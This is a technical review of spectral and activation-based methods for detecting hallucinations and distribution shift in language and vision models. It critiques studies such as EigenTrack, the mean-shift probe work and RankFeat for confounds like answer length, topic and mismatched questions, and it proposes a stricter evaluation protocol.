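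One of those properties may be the size of the activations. The eigenvalues sum to the average squared length of the vectors in the window, so a classifier can use that sum without any information about how the variance is divided between directions.

The attribution method, SHAP, assigns each feature a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. It calculates this share by averaging how much the prediction changes when the feature is added to different sets of the other features. On LLaMa 3B, the GRU's most influential features were KL divergence, the leading gaps and entropy. The top ten features accounted for nearly 80% of the total attribution, compared with the 45% they would have accounted for if all 22 had contributed equally.

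A high SHAP value means that the trained classifier uses a feature, but a retrained classifier might do as well without it. If KL divergence and entropy carried identical information and the classifier relied on both equally, SHAP would split the credit between them, but removing KL divergence and retraining would not reduce accuracy. The plain RNN, which relied mostly on the mean, median, entropy and largest eigenvalue, still reached 0.832 on LLaMa 3B, against 0.861 for the GRU. This suggests that most of the accuracy does not depend on the MP law, though the RNN had access to all the features.

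There is also a mathematical reason to expect KL divergence and Wasserstein distance from the MP law to contribute modestly. For windows of a fixed shape, the law depends only on the noise variance, so both measures are further summaries of the same eigenvalues. They could still help by capturing details that the other features miss.

A good test would be to train the GRU three times on the same data: with all the features, without the three MP features, and with the MP law replaced by a spectrum of equal eigenvalues. If the third version did as well as the first, the MP features would be useful because they measure how unequal the eigenvalues are, not because they use the MP law. That seems likely for 30-token windows, where the law predicts nearly equal eigenvalues.

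### Higher concentration and higher entropy

Ettori and colleagues say the higher sum of the five largest eigenvalues in hallucinated text means that its variance is concentrated in a few directions. But that sum can rise while the leading directions' share of the variance falls, as explained earlier. That pattern also fits their findings that hallucinated text has higher entropy, a higher median eigenvalue and a lower KL divergence from the MP law. The table shows this with two invented spectra of 30 eigenvalues.

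| Summary | Factual | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest eigenvalues | 20 each | 24 each |
| Other 25 eigenvalues | 1 each | 4 each |
| Sum of the five largest | 100 | 120 |
| Their share of the variance | 80% | 55% |
| Median eigenvalue | 1 | 4 |
| Spectral entropy, in nats | 2.43 | 3.03 |

The sum, median and entropy all change in the reported direction, and the second spectrum is closer to the nearly flat spectrum that noise would produce. But its variance is less concentrated than in the first.

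True concentration in the top five directions can also accompany higher entropy. Let c be their share of the variance. The total entropy is then

H = −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c) + cH₅ + (1 − c)H₂₅

where H₅ is the entropy within the top five and H₂₅ is the entropy within the other 25. If the top five become more equal, H₅ rises and can outweigh the effect of a larger c.

For example, suppose the top five eigenvalues are 60, 5, 5, 5 and 5, and the other 25 are 0.8 each. If the top five become 17 each and the others fall to 0.6, the top five's share rises from 80% to 85%, and the entropy also rises, from 1.87 to 2.27. The gap would show this change, because the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second falls from 12 to 1. Plotting the top five's share as well as their sum would show which explanation fits.

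Other descriptions are harder to reconcile. In explaining why the method works, the short paper says that hallucinations and out-of-distribution inputs produce "reduced entropy, and widened gaps". But its results section reports higher entropy for hallucinations, and Ettori writes in the executive summary that the gaps narrow. Lower entropy and wider gaps would mean that hallucinated text moves away from noise, which is the opposite of EigenTrack's main hypothesis.

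### Labels from mismatched questions

To obtain hallucinations, Ettori and colleagues paired each passage with either its true question or an unrelated one written by LLaMa 8B. According to the executive summary, they swapped the question half the time, and the passage did not contain the answer to the new one. A larger language model, such as LLaMa 8B, then judged whether the smaller model had hallucinated.

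This procedure produces many examples without human annotators, but it makes hallucination closely related to the kind of question. Suppose half of 1,000 answers are to mismatched questions, and the judge labels 90% of those as hallucinations and 10% of the rest. Suppose also that a detector recognises every mismatch but cannot tell true answers from false ones.

If one picks a hallucinated and a factual answer at random, there is an 81% chance that the hallucinated answer comes from a mismatched question and the factual one from a matching question. The detector ranks these pairs correctly. There is an 18% chance that both answers come from the same kind of question, which is a tie and counts as half. The detector's AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, slightly above EigenTrack's 0.894 on LLaMa 7B. The percentages are invented, but they show that a detector can reach a high AUROC without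 any information about whether the answers are true.

The classifier could recognise a mismatch in several ways. Each answer token draws on the passage and the question through attention, so whether the two match can affect the token's activations. A language model wrote the unrelated questions, while people wrote most of the originals, so the questions could also differ in style. A model that lacks the information it needs may hedge, refuse or write a longer answer. A window that includes prompt tokens would also give the classifier direct access to the question.

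The near-chance AUROC at the start of an answer is some evidence against that last possibility. If the first windows contained the question and the classifier could recognise a mismatch from it, detection should already have been good. But if the windows contained only answer tokens, the first window would have had a single nonzero eigenvalue and little information. The later rise in AUROC could reflect a response to either falsehood or mismatch.

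The judge also adds some uncertainty. LLaMa 8B may have both written the unrelated questions and judged the answers, and even the larger GPT-4o-mini often disagreed with people in *The Illusion of Progress*. A judge given an irrelevant question might also call a true answer hallucinated because it does not come from the passage.

Binkowski and colleagues avoided the swap. They gave models the 10,000 ordinary questions from HaluEval, had GPT-4o-mini label the answers, and discarded those it could not classify. LapEigvals reached 0.874 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.828 with Llama 3.2 3B. These figures look close to those Ettori and colleagues report for LapEigvals, but they measure detection of errors the models made on their own, which is closer to how people would use a detector.

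The published figures pool matching and mismatched questions, but Ettori and colleagues could check for the problem by calculating AUROC separately for each group from their existing data. In the example above, the mismatch detector would score 0.5 in each group, whereas a detector of false answers would score well above 0.5 in both.

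## Testing the signal against length, topic and simpler detectors

Like mismatched questions, other differences between right and wrong answers can give a detector a high AUROC without any information about truth. Wrong answers tend to be longer and more common in some topics, and in many test sets they come from a different writer. A spectral score could respond to any of these differences. Researchers can rule each one out by holding it fixed while truth varies, or by checking whether a detector that uses only that difference does just as well.

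### Answer length

*The Illusion of Progress* compared several hallucination scores with answer length. The table shows each score's correlation with length, followed by its AUROC when the prompt included five example answers and GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels. The last three rows are detectors that use only length.

| Score | Correlation, Llama | Correlation, Mistral | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral |
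|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Log determinant | −0.19 | 0.31 | 0.648 | 0.641 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length of one answer | — | — | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of sampled answers | — | — | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of sampled lengths | — | — | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Effective rank does almost exactly as well as counting the words in one answer. EigenScore beats average length by 0.026 for Llama but trails it by 0.019 for Mistral. Without the example answers, it leads by 0.006 and 0.011, respectively. These are small gains for a method that needs access to activations. Semantic entropy, which does not need activations, beats average length for both models.

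Effective rank can increase with length because each extra token can add a direction. EigenScore is always computed from a matrix with ten rows, so its correlation with length must come from the answers themselves. Perhaps longer answers have more ways to differ by the last token.

A score can also correlate with length because it detects errors and wrong answers tend to be longer, even if it does not respond to length directly. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests for this with a partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of correctness from both the score and the length before comparing them. The paper's score measures confidence in the first token of an answer. For Llama, its correlation with length weakened from −0.16 to −0.02 on one set of questions, so correctness explained most of it. On TriviaQA, it weakened only from −0.23 to −0.18.

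Correctness cannot explain a correlation as large as EigenScore's. Writing S for the score, L for length and E for error, the partial correlation is

(r_SL − r_SE r_LE) / √[(1 − r_SE²)(1 − r_LE²)]

Suppose errors correlate at 0.4 with EigenScore and 0.3 with length, which is roughly what the AUROCs for Llama imply. The partial correlation between EigenScore and length, controlling for errors, is then (0.83 − 0.12)/0.87, or about 0.81, slightly below the original 0.83.

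Even so, length accounts for only 68% of the variance in EigenScore for Llama and 80% for Mistral (the squares of the unrounded correlations). The rest could contain some information about truth. Adding EigenScore to a predictor that already uses length would test this. *HalluCXR* (2026) runs this kind of test with other features, for language models that describe chest X-rays. Length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the language model's confidence and two features of the query raised it only to 0.858. *The Illusion of Progress* does not report the equivalent figure for EigenScore.

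Part of the length signal there may come from refusals, which the paper counts as hallucinations. With example answers in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 questions in one dataset, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers labelled hallucinations. A refusal is longer than the one- or two-word answers in the examples, and detecting it requires no knowledge of the facts.

Longer texts also give a model more chances to make a mistake. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, 40% of answers with ten claims contain an error, compared with 87% of answers with forty. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth. But the uncertainty scores in that study had no consistent relationship with length, so each score needs to be checked against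 length separately.

One such check computes AUROC separately for answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided answers into four groups by length, and its detector scored between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group. A detector that used only length would have done much worse. However, answers in the longest group ranged from 174 to 854 characters, so length could have helped there. A stricter test would pair each wrong answer with a right one that has the same number of tokens.

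### Relevance, coherence and topic

The experiment by Yeats and colleagues gives the most direct evidence about what spectral scores measure. They started with 550 correct question-and-answer pairs: 400 multiplications, 70 dates of historical events, and 80 counts of how often a word appears in a list. Each response repeats the question before giving a number, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They then changed one property of the text at a time and ran the result through Llama 3.1 8B.

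The table gives AUROCs for the most severe version of each change, on a mixed set of 75 multiplications, 70 dates and 80 counts.

| Change | Is the response still true? | Hidden Score | Spectral entropy | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | no | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| "Not" before the number | no | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Prompt asks about another topic | yes | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
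| Four conflicting repetitions | only the last one | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Last 30% cut off | makes no claim | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Hidden Score is far better at detecting an irrelevant response than a false one, even though the irrelevant response is a true statement. Its best result for irrelevance comes from the first layer, where the model has done little processing. A likely explanation is repetition. In an ordinary example, the question appears in both the prompt and the response, so many tokens have near-duplicates and the Gram determinant is small. If the prompt contains a different question, there are fewer duplicates and the determinant grows, whether or not the model knows the answer.

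Yeats and colleagues present the second row as a test of underconfidence. The milder versions insert "probably" or "maybe", but the most severe inserts "not", which makes a correct statement false. The AUROCs in that row therefore measure sensitivity to negation more than to hedging.

The kind of error also matters in natural text. On FAVA-Annotation, Sriramanan and colleagues found that Hidden Score reached 0.81 for texts with invented content, 0.68 for wrong entities, 0.59 for wrong relations (tested on only 50 texts) and 0.56 for subjective claims. The same detector can therefore look much better on a dataset with more invented content.

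Mixing topics does most of the damage to Hidden Score's AUROC for wrong numbers. It averaged 0.71 within the three topics, with a high of 0.92 on arithmetic, but fell to 0.57 on the mixed set. Suppose there are three topics of equal size whose scores do not overlap. If one picks a wrong and a right answer at random, they come from different topics two-thirds of the time. The score then depends only on which topic scores higher, so the ranking is correct in half of these cases. The AUROC for the mixed set should therefore be

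(1/3) × average AUROC within topics + (2/3) × 0.5

The formula gives 0.57 for Hidden Score and 0.56 for spectral entropy, both matching the reported values, and 0.58 for the Attention Score, compared with the reported 0.60. The agreement is a little lucky, since the best layer differs between topics, but it suggests that differences between topics almost completely hide the differences between right and wrong answers.

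The best layer for Hidden Score was 30 for arithmetic and 16 for history, counting from zero. Yeats and colleagues report the highest AUROC over all 32 layers in each case, so a detector with one layer chosen in advance would score lower than reported on at least one topic.

Sriramanan and colleagues also checked whether topic matters by comparing the average Attention Score across three sources of FAVA-Annotation texts. The averages were −4.97, −4.94 and −5.12, which they consider consistent. But a difference of 0.18 could still matter if the scores of right and wrong texts are close together. An AUROC for each source would have been more informative.

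### Normalising against altered answers

Yeats and colleagues propose a way to remove the effect of topic. They find the number in the response and replace it with six others, obtained by adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5. They compute the score f for the original text H and for each altered version, and then calculate

f*(H) = (f(H) − μ)/s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the six altered versions' scores. A correct answer should score lower than its altered versions, while a wrong answer should look much like them.

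Suppose a correct arithmetic answer scores 3.0 and its six altered versions score 3.4, 3.4, 3.5, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.6. The altered versions have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so the normalised score is about −6. If a correct history answer and its altered versions each score 5 points higher than their arithmetic counterparts, the normalised score is still about −6. Normalising removes the difference between topics, the effect of anything else the seven versions share, such as wording, and most of the effect of length.

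On the mixed set, this raised the AUROC of the Hidden Score for the smallest errors from 0.56 to 0.96. Spectral entropy also reached 0.96, and the Attention Score reached 0.89. This is good evidence that activations contain information about whether these numbers are right, and that comparisons between different texts obscure it.

However, the test favoured the method. In the counting questions, the smallest errors are off by exactly one, so one of the six altered versions is always the correct answer. This lowers μ and makes the wrong original look higher by comparison. The advantage can't explain the whole result, because the method also separated right answers from much larger errors.

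The method is harder to use in practice because it requires locating the tokens that contain the answer and choosing plausible replacements. This is easy when the answer is a number, but a wrong explanation may have no single part to replace. Replacing a person's name can change the number of tokens and the name's familiarity, and either could affect the spectrum. Yeats and colleagues suggest that another language model could locate the answer.

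The method also needs seven runs of the text through the model instead of one. Those runs also give the probability of each of the seven numbers, so a simpler detector could check whether the original number is the most probable. Yeats and colleagues do not make this comparison, so the spectrum may add no information beyond the output probabilities.

### Clues in the wording

Many benchmarks use prewritten answers, and the false ones are often generated by a language model. A detector may then learn to recognise how the false answers are written. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors, including INSIDE, on six datasets, four of which put the answer text in the prompt. On HaluEval, one of the four, a control that used only word overlap, with no activations, reached an AUROC of 0.98.

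That figure is hard to interpret because the published formula compares the false answer with the correct one. It gives one number per pair, so ranking the two answers requires a further step. The formula also needs a reference answer, which an ordinary detector would not have. EigenTrack also used material from HaluEval, but its models wrote their own answers, so it does not have this particular problem.

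A clearer control is to give the detector the answer without the question. In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura did this with classifiers trained on activations. On questions about long financial documents, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.97 when the model processed the document, the question and the answer. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the improvement over the baseline, so most of what looked like checking the answer against the document was possible without the document.

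The effect was much weaker on TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers. This check would be easy to repeat for a spectral score by computing the spectrum of the answer alone and measuring how much AUROC remains.

On the two datasets without answers in the prompt, HaluBench and RAGTruth, Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that detectors trained without labels were close to chance. Two classifiers trained on labelled activations reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on HaluBench, but all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. RAGTruth had only 500 examples, and a fifth were held out for testing. With 100 test examples, the standard error is about 0.06, so an AUROC of 0.60, about what D-Score achieved on RAGTruth summaries, would be difficult to distinguish from chance.

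### Linear probes

A linear probe, about the simplest detector that uses activations, multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and flags the answer if the sum is high. It uses the position of an activation, while spectral scores use how activations vary. If a probe does as well as a spectral detector on the same labelled data, there is little reason to compute eigenvalues.

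Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using the last-token activation of each response in three sets of prewritten responses. They measured the vector from the average activation for factual responses to the average for hallucinated ones, which they call the mean shift, and tested how much of the probes' accuracy depended on it.

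| Information available to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole activation, with large weights penalised | 0.952 |
| Whole activation, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Position along the mean shift only | 0.834 |
| Everything except the mean shift | 0.499 |

L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, helps because an activation has thousands of numbers and a probe can easily fit chance patterns in them. Length does not explain the result. It scored between 0.51 and 0.61 on its own, and removing its effect changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.003.

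The mean shift accounts for less than 3% of the variance. Spectral methods may therefore miss it, because a direction can separate true responses from false ones without being among the directions of greatest variance. In one comparison on TruthfulQA, probes restricted to the five directions of greatest variance scored 0.795, while probes using five directions chosen to separate the two classes scored 0.926.

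#### What the test leaves open

Lee and colleagues conclude that the signal is a mean shift and not a difference in covariance. The 0.499 is weak evidence against a difference in covariance, because a linear probe can hardly detect one. For example, if factual and hallucinated activations had the same mean and symmetric distributions, but hallucinated ones had four times the variance along ten directions, a linear probe would score 0.5, because any weighted sum of the activations would have the same average in both classes. Summing the squared distances from the mean along those ten directions would give an AUROC of about 0.98 for normally distributed data.

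A small neural network can learn from squared distances, so it is a more relevant check. Lee and colleagues trained one with 256 hidden units on the same activations, and its AUROC was within 0.002 of the linear probe's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. A large, easily learned covariance signal is therefore unlikely, but a subtle one is still possible, because the covariance matrix of 4,096 dimensions has more than 8 million distinct entries and the smallest dataset had only 4,135 examples. The linear probe's AUROC was also already 0.952, which left little room for improvement.

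Their other two tests are less convincing. One finds the directions along which the two classes differ most in variance, but then trains a linear probe on the positions along those directions, and a linear probe cannot use the difference in variance. It scored 0.834. Squaring the positions first would have been a better test.

The other compares the 20 largest eigenvalues of the two classes on TruthfulQA and finds correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. But any two lists that fall steeply from a large first value are highly correlated. For example, the spectra (8, 4, 2, 1) and (16, 4, 1, 0.5) have a correlation of 0.98, although the leading direction has 53% of the variance in the first and 74% in the second.

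All of these tests also use a different matrix from D-Score, Hidden Score and EigenTrack. Lee and colleagues stack one activation from each of many responses, so their covariance describes how responses differ. A detector that stacks the tokens of one answer measures variation within that answer, which a last-token activation may not reveal. The mean-shift study therefore shows that a simple probe is a strong competitor, but it does not show that within-answer spectra are uninformative.

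#### Transfer to other data

The probe's accuracy depends heavily on the data. The mean shifts of different datasets had an average cosine similarity of about 0.12, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA. The probe for Mistral averaged 0.93 when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, but 0.70 when it was trained on one dataset and adapted to another with 500 labelled examples.

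The mean shift from prewritten TruthfulQA responses did no better than chance on text that the model wrote itself. Lee and colleagues applied it to 817 answers generated by Qwen2.5 7B, and the AUROC was 0.477. They attribute this failure to a real difference between the two settings. The same failure would occur if the mean shift reflected how the prewritten false responses were worded, and their experiments do not fully separate the two explanations.

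In one causal test, moving Qwen's activations along the mean shift changed its accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 5.8 percentage points, while moving them along ten random directions produced no clear trend. This supports a link between the mean shift and truthfulness, although the test covers only one model and one dataset.

Probes trained on generated answers can still work, as the 0.91 on HaluBench shows, but they need enough labels. Sriramanan and colleagues trained classifiers on activations from little more than 200 FAVA-Annotation texts and reached only 0.56 to 0.57. The Attention Score, which needs no training, reached 0.72 on the same dataset. Ettori and colleagues had labels for training EigenTrack but did not compare it with a linear probe trained on the same activations, which is probably the most important comparison missing from their results.

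### Why LLM-Check scored exactly 0.500

In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, LLM-Check has an AUROC of 0.500 on every dataset, which they do not explain. Random scores would also give an AUROC close to 0.5, but the chance of all three averages rounding to 0.500 would be roughly one in a thousand. LLM-Check much more likely gave every response the same score, which makes every pair a tie and the AUROC exactly 0.5.

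The choice of activations probably caused this. Lee and colleagues tested all the methods in this comparison on the same stored activations, and they describe storing only the activation at the last token of each response. Hidden Score needs a matrix of activations from many tokens. With a single activation h, the Gram matrix is one number, the squared length of h, and the score is its logarithm.

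That number would still differ between responses, so something else must have made it constant. Subtracting the average row (centring) would do this, because the average of one row is the row itself and the result is always zero. A small constant added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero would then give every response the same score. Scaling each activation to a fixed length would also make the scores identical. Sriramanan and colleagues found that centring made no noticeable difference to Hidden Score, but they used whole texts, where centring removes one direction out of many.

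Only the code could confirm which of these happened. In either case, the 0.500 is not evidence of how Hidden Score compares with a linear probe. INSIDE's 0.565 in the same table may have a similar problem, because EigenScore needs several sampled answers to each question and the responses were prewritten.

### A test protocol

A convincing test of a spectral detector would combine these checks:

1. **Use the model's own answers.** Let the model answer ordinary questions, have people verify a sample of the labels, and analyse refusals separately.
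2. **Match lengths.** Pair each wrong answer with a right one on the same topic and with the same number of tokens. If answers have to be cut, cut both at the same point.
3. **Hold out whole topics.** Train on some subjects and test on others, then report AUROC within each topic as well as for all topics together.
4. **Fix the settings in advance.** Choose the layer, the threshold and whether high or low scores indicate errors on separate data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu fixed their classifiers' layers at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth before seeing any results.
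5. **Train simple baselines on the same data.** These should include length alone, the answer without its question, the model's token probabilities, and a regularised linear probe.
6. **Measure the gain.** Combine the baselines into one detector, add the spectral features, and report how much AUROC rises on the held-out topics.
7. **Shuffle the labels and repeat everything.** The AUROC should return to about 0.5. If it doesn't, information about the labels has leaked into the test.

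The third step should also cover how familiar each subject is. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether its output is true. If so, a detector could do well by flagging obscure subjects, yet miss false statements about famous ones.

Centring makes the sixth step easier to interpret. If the linear probe uses an answer's average activation and the spectral features come from the centred matrix, a shift in the average cannot affect the spectrum, so any gain must come from how the token activations vary around their average.

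Detecting a small gain in AUROC requires a large test set. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.009. Two detectors tested on the same answers tend to make similar mistakes, so the difference between their AUROCs can be estimated more precisely. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is about 0.004, and a gain of 0.015 would be clear. With 100 answers of each kind, that standard error would be 0.012, and the same gain could easily be due to chance.

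### False alarms when errors are rare

Most of these experiments use datasets in which about half the answers are wrong. On FAVA-Annotation, Hidden Score caught 12% of hallucinated texts at a threshold that flagged 5% of the others. If it performed at the same rates on 10,000 answers of which only 2% were false, it would catch 24 of the 200 false answers and wrongly flag 490 of the 9,800 true ones.

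Only 24 of the 514 alarms (4.7%) would be correct, so a reviewer would read about 21 answers for every error found. The detector would miss the other 176 false answers. Reviewing answers at random would find one error in every 50, so the detector is only slightly useful.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would do better but still raise many false alarms. If its scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both classes, it catches about 75% of errors at the same 5% false-alarm rate, which gives 150 correct alarms and 490 false ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the company would have to raise the threshold until only 1% of true answers triggered one, and the detector would then catch only about half the errors.

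Setting that threshold takes far more data than most of these studies have. FAVA-Annotation has 167 texts without errors, so a 1% false-alarm rate corresponds to fewer than two of them. With 1,000 correct answers, about ten would exceed the threshold, and the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

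## Spectral signals of distribution shift

Detecting a change in a system's inputs can mean flagging a single unfamiliar input, such as a legal question sent to a general-knowledge assistant, or identifying a shift across a whole batch or stream, as when more and more users start writing in another language.

For a single input, the rows of the activation matrix can be its tokens or image positions. A detector can also reduce the input to one vector and compare it with the covariance of many familiar inputs. For a batch, each row is a different input, and the detector compares the covariance of the new rows with that of a reference set. A batch detector can detect changes too small to see in any one input.

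### RankFeat and the leading singular value

The best-known spectral method for single inputs is *RankFeat* (Song, Sebe and Wang, 2022). A late layer of an image classifier produces a feature map, which has one activation vector for each position in a coarse grid over the image. *RankFeat* reports that feature maps of images from unfamiliar categories tended to have a much larger leading singular value than those of familiar images, while the other singular values were about the same for both groups.

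RankFeat removes the leading component. If X is the feature map, s₁ its largest singular value, and u₁ and v₁ the matching singular vectors, the rest of the network receives

X′ = X − s₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The network then produces a number y′ for each category, and the image's energy score is log Σ exp(y′). A low score marks the image as unfamiliar. Removing the component changed the predicted category for most unfamiliar images but for few familiar ones.

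On ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, RankFeat's average AUROC was 0.922 across four sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.867 for the best earlier method. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepted 37% of unfamiliar ones, down from 55%. At a single layer, removing more components raised the false-positive rate from 40% with one removed to 58% with two and 62% with three.

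Song and colleagues' mathematical explanation is incomplete. They prove an upper bound on the score that depends on the sum of the singular values that remain after s₁ is removed, and they argue that removing a larger s₁ lowers the bound more. But they also say that the remaining singular values are similar for both kinds of image, so the final bound is similar too and cannot explain why the scores differ.

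They also measured the KL divergence between each spectrum and a fitted MP law. At the last block of layers, the average was 18.36 for familiar images and 18.24 for unfamiliar ones, so distance from the MP law hardly distinguished them. After they removed the strongest direction, the averages were 17.07 and 15.79. Unfamiliar images looked closer to noise only after this removal, whereas EigenTrack's hypothesis is that unfamiliar input weakens the strongest directions.

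The matrix is uncentred, and Song and colleagues treat its entries as non-negative, so the leading component is probably close to the average activation repeated at every position. A larger s₁ may just mean that unfamiliar images produced larger or more uniform activations.

RankFeat did much worse in later comparisons. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested it and many other methods on four benchmarks. The table compares its AUROC with that of a simple baseline, the network's highest category probability. "Near" sets are harder to tell from the familiar images than "far" sets.

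| Familiar images | RankFeat, near | RankFeat, far | Highest probability, near | Highest probability, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.759 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.619 | 0.671 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.569 | 0.382 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.510 | 0.539 | 0.760 | 0.852 |

The baseline outperforms RankFeat in every comparison. On ImageNet-200, RankFeat's far score is well below 0.5, which means it usually rated unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones. Two other methods that modify activations, ReAct and ASH, scored 0.937 and 0.957 on the far sets for ImageNet-1K.

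A different choice of test images cannot explain the drop. The benchmark's far group for ImageNet-1K has three sets, and two of them come from collections on which Song and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.919 and 0.917 for RankFeat. Those two scores add up to 1.836, but the benchmark's average of 0.539 gives a total of only 1.617 for all three sets. RankFeat must therefore have done much worse on at least one of the shared collections. The network is a more likely cause, since Song and colleagues mainly used a ResNetv2-101 and the benchmark used a ResNet-50.

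*RankFeat&RankWeight* (Song, Wang and Sebe, 2023) later also removed the leading component of a weight matrix and reported an AUROC of 0.962 on ImageNet-1k. *RankOOD* (2025) still lists RankFeat far behind the highest-probability baseline on CIFAR-100. RankFeat's false-positive rates are 81% on near sets and 69% on far sets, compared with 55% and 59% for the baseline. These figures probably come from the same benchmark runs and so are not an independent replication.

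*EigenScore* (2025), which is unrelated to the INSIDE score of the same name, uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. It computes eigenvalues from a covariance matrix that describes the model's uncertainty about the clean image behind a noisy one, rather than the variation among activations. The leading eigenvalues and their sum were larger for unfamiliar images, and *EigenScore* improved AUROC by up to 2% over the best baseline.

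### Distance from familiar activations

A detector can also compare one activation vector z with the mean μ and covariance Σ of familiar inputs. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

Σᵢ (uᵢᵀ(z − μ))²/λᵢ

where uᵢ and λᵢ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of Σ. With eigenvalues of 4 and 1, moving 2 units from the mean along the leading direction gives 4/4 = 1, while moving 2 units along the other direction gives 4/1 = 4. A displacement therefore counts for more in directions where familiar inputs hardly vary.

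*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) tested several versions of the Mahalanobis distance on modern vision networks. Performance depended heavily on the network. The average false-positive rate of one version was 25% for a large vision transformer trained on a broad collection of images, but 46% for a smaller one trained only on ImageNet-1k. Networks that were more accurate on familiar images were not reliably better at detecting unfamiliar ones.

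In one network, most of the useful information was in the low-variance directions, which summaries based on the largest eigenvalues would miss. Janiak and colleagues could also predict detection performance from familiar images alone. Their predictor multiplies the local dimension of the data by how steeply the eigenvalues decline within each category.

The distance needs no labels for new inputs, which makes it convenient for monitoring. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) applies it to a fake-speech detector that represents each recording by 1,024 numbers. The monitor builds two reference profiles from the training recordings and measures each new recording's distance from both. Some eigenvalues of the estimated covariance are close to zero, and dividing by them would make the distance unstable. The method therefore uses shrinkage, which blends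 the estimated covariance with one that has equal variance in every direction.

### EigenTrack on legal questions

Ettori and colleagues tested the EigenTrack pipeline on unfamiliar text as well as hallucinations. They treated WebQuestions, which contains general questions, as familiar and Eurlex, which covers European Union law, as unfamiliar. The GRU version's AUROC ranged from 0.855 for LLaMa 1B to 0.958 for LLaVa 7B. They also report four simpler scores for the three LLaMa models.

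| Detector | LLaMa 1B | LLaMa 3B | LLaMa 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrack (GRU) | 0.855 | 0.892 | 0.924 |
| ODIN | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.921 |
| Cosine distance | 0.819 | 0.877 | 0.920 |
| Energy score | 0.832 | 0.852 | 0.890 |
| Highest probability | 0.701 | 0.710 | 0.720 |

EigenTrack's AUROC is higher than the best alternative's by 0.023 on the smallest model, 0.015 on the next and 0.003 on LLaMa 7B. With 1,000 questions from each source, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.92 would be about 0.006, so the last difference could easily be due to chance.

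EigenTrack also had a large advantage because Ettori and colleagues trained it on questions labelled by source, while the other four scores used no examples of the shift. They call the comparison fair because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but that does not remove the advantage of training on labels. A trained classifier can learn what is distinctive about Eurlex, which may not help it recognise medical questions, for example. Here too, comparing EigenTrack with a linear probe trained on the same labels would be fairer, as would testing EigenTrack on a source absent from its training data.

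The shift is probably easy to detect from the text alone. Legal questions contain words such as "directive" and "regulation" that rarely appear in general ones, and a classifier that only counts words might separate the two sources almost perfectly. Ettori and colleagues say the models were not trained on the Eurlex questions, but EU legislation is freely available online, so their training data probably included a good deal of similar text.

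It is also unclear whether the legal questions moved the spectrum toward noise, because the published plots of spectral features over time compare factual answers with hallucinated ones, not web questions with legal ones. As in the hallucination test, the two classes, here web and legal questions, seem to differ in many ways, since even the worst set of three features reached 0.724 on LLaMa 7B.

### A change that leaves every eigenvalue the same

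Comparing the spectrum computed from a new batch of inputs with the old spectrum can miss a large change.

Suppose the reference activations have the covariance matrix from the first example, with rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5) and eigenvalues 4 and 1. Rotating the activations by 90 degrees gives a covariance matrix with rows (2.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 2.5). The two coordinates were positively correlated and are now negatively correlated. But the eigenvalues are still 4 and 1, so the entropy, the participation ratio and the distance from the MP law are unchanged.

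The rotation could still affect what the network does. If the next layer uses the sum of the two coordinates, the variance of that sum falls from 2.5 + 2.5 + 3 = 8 to 2.5 + 2.5 − 3 = 2.

Janiak and colleagues sort the new and reference eigenvalues from largest to smallest, then measure shift by the relative change at each rank, (λᵢ(new) − λᵢ(reference))/λᵢ(reference). They interpret a value near zero as a sign that the corresponding direction is stable, but the example shows that the value can be near zero even when the largest eigenvalue belongs to a different direction in each batch.

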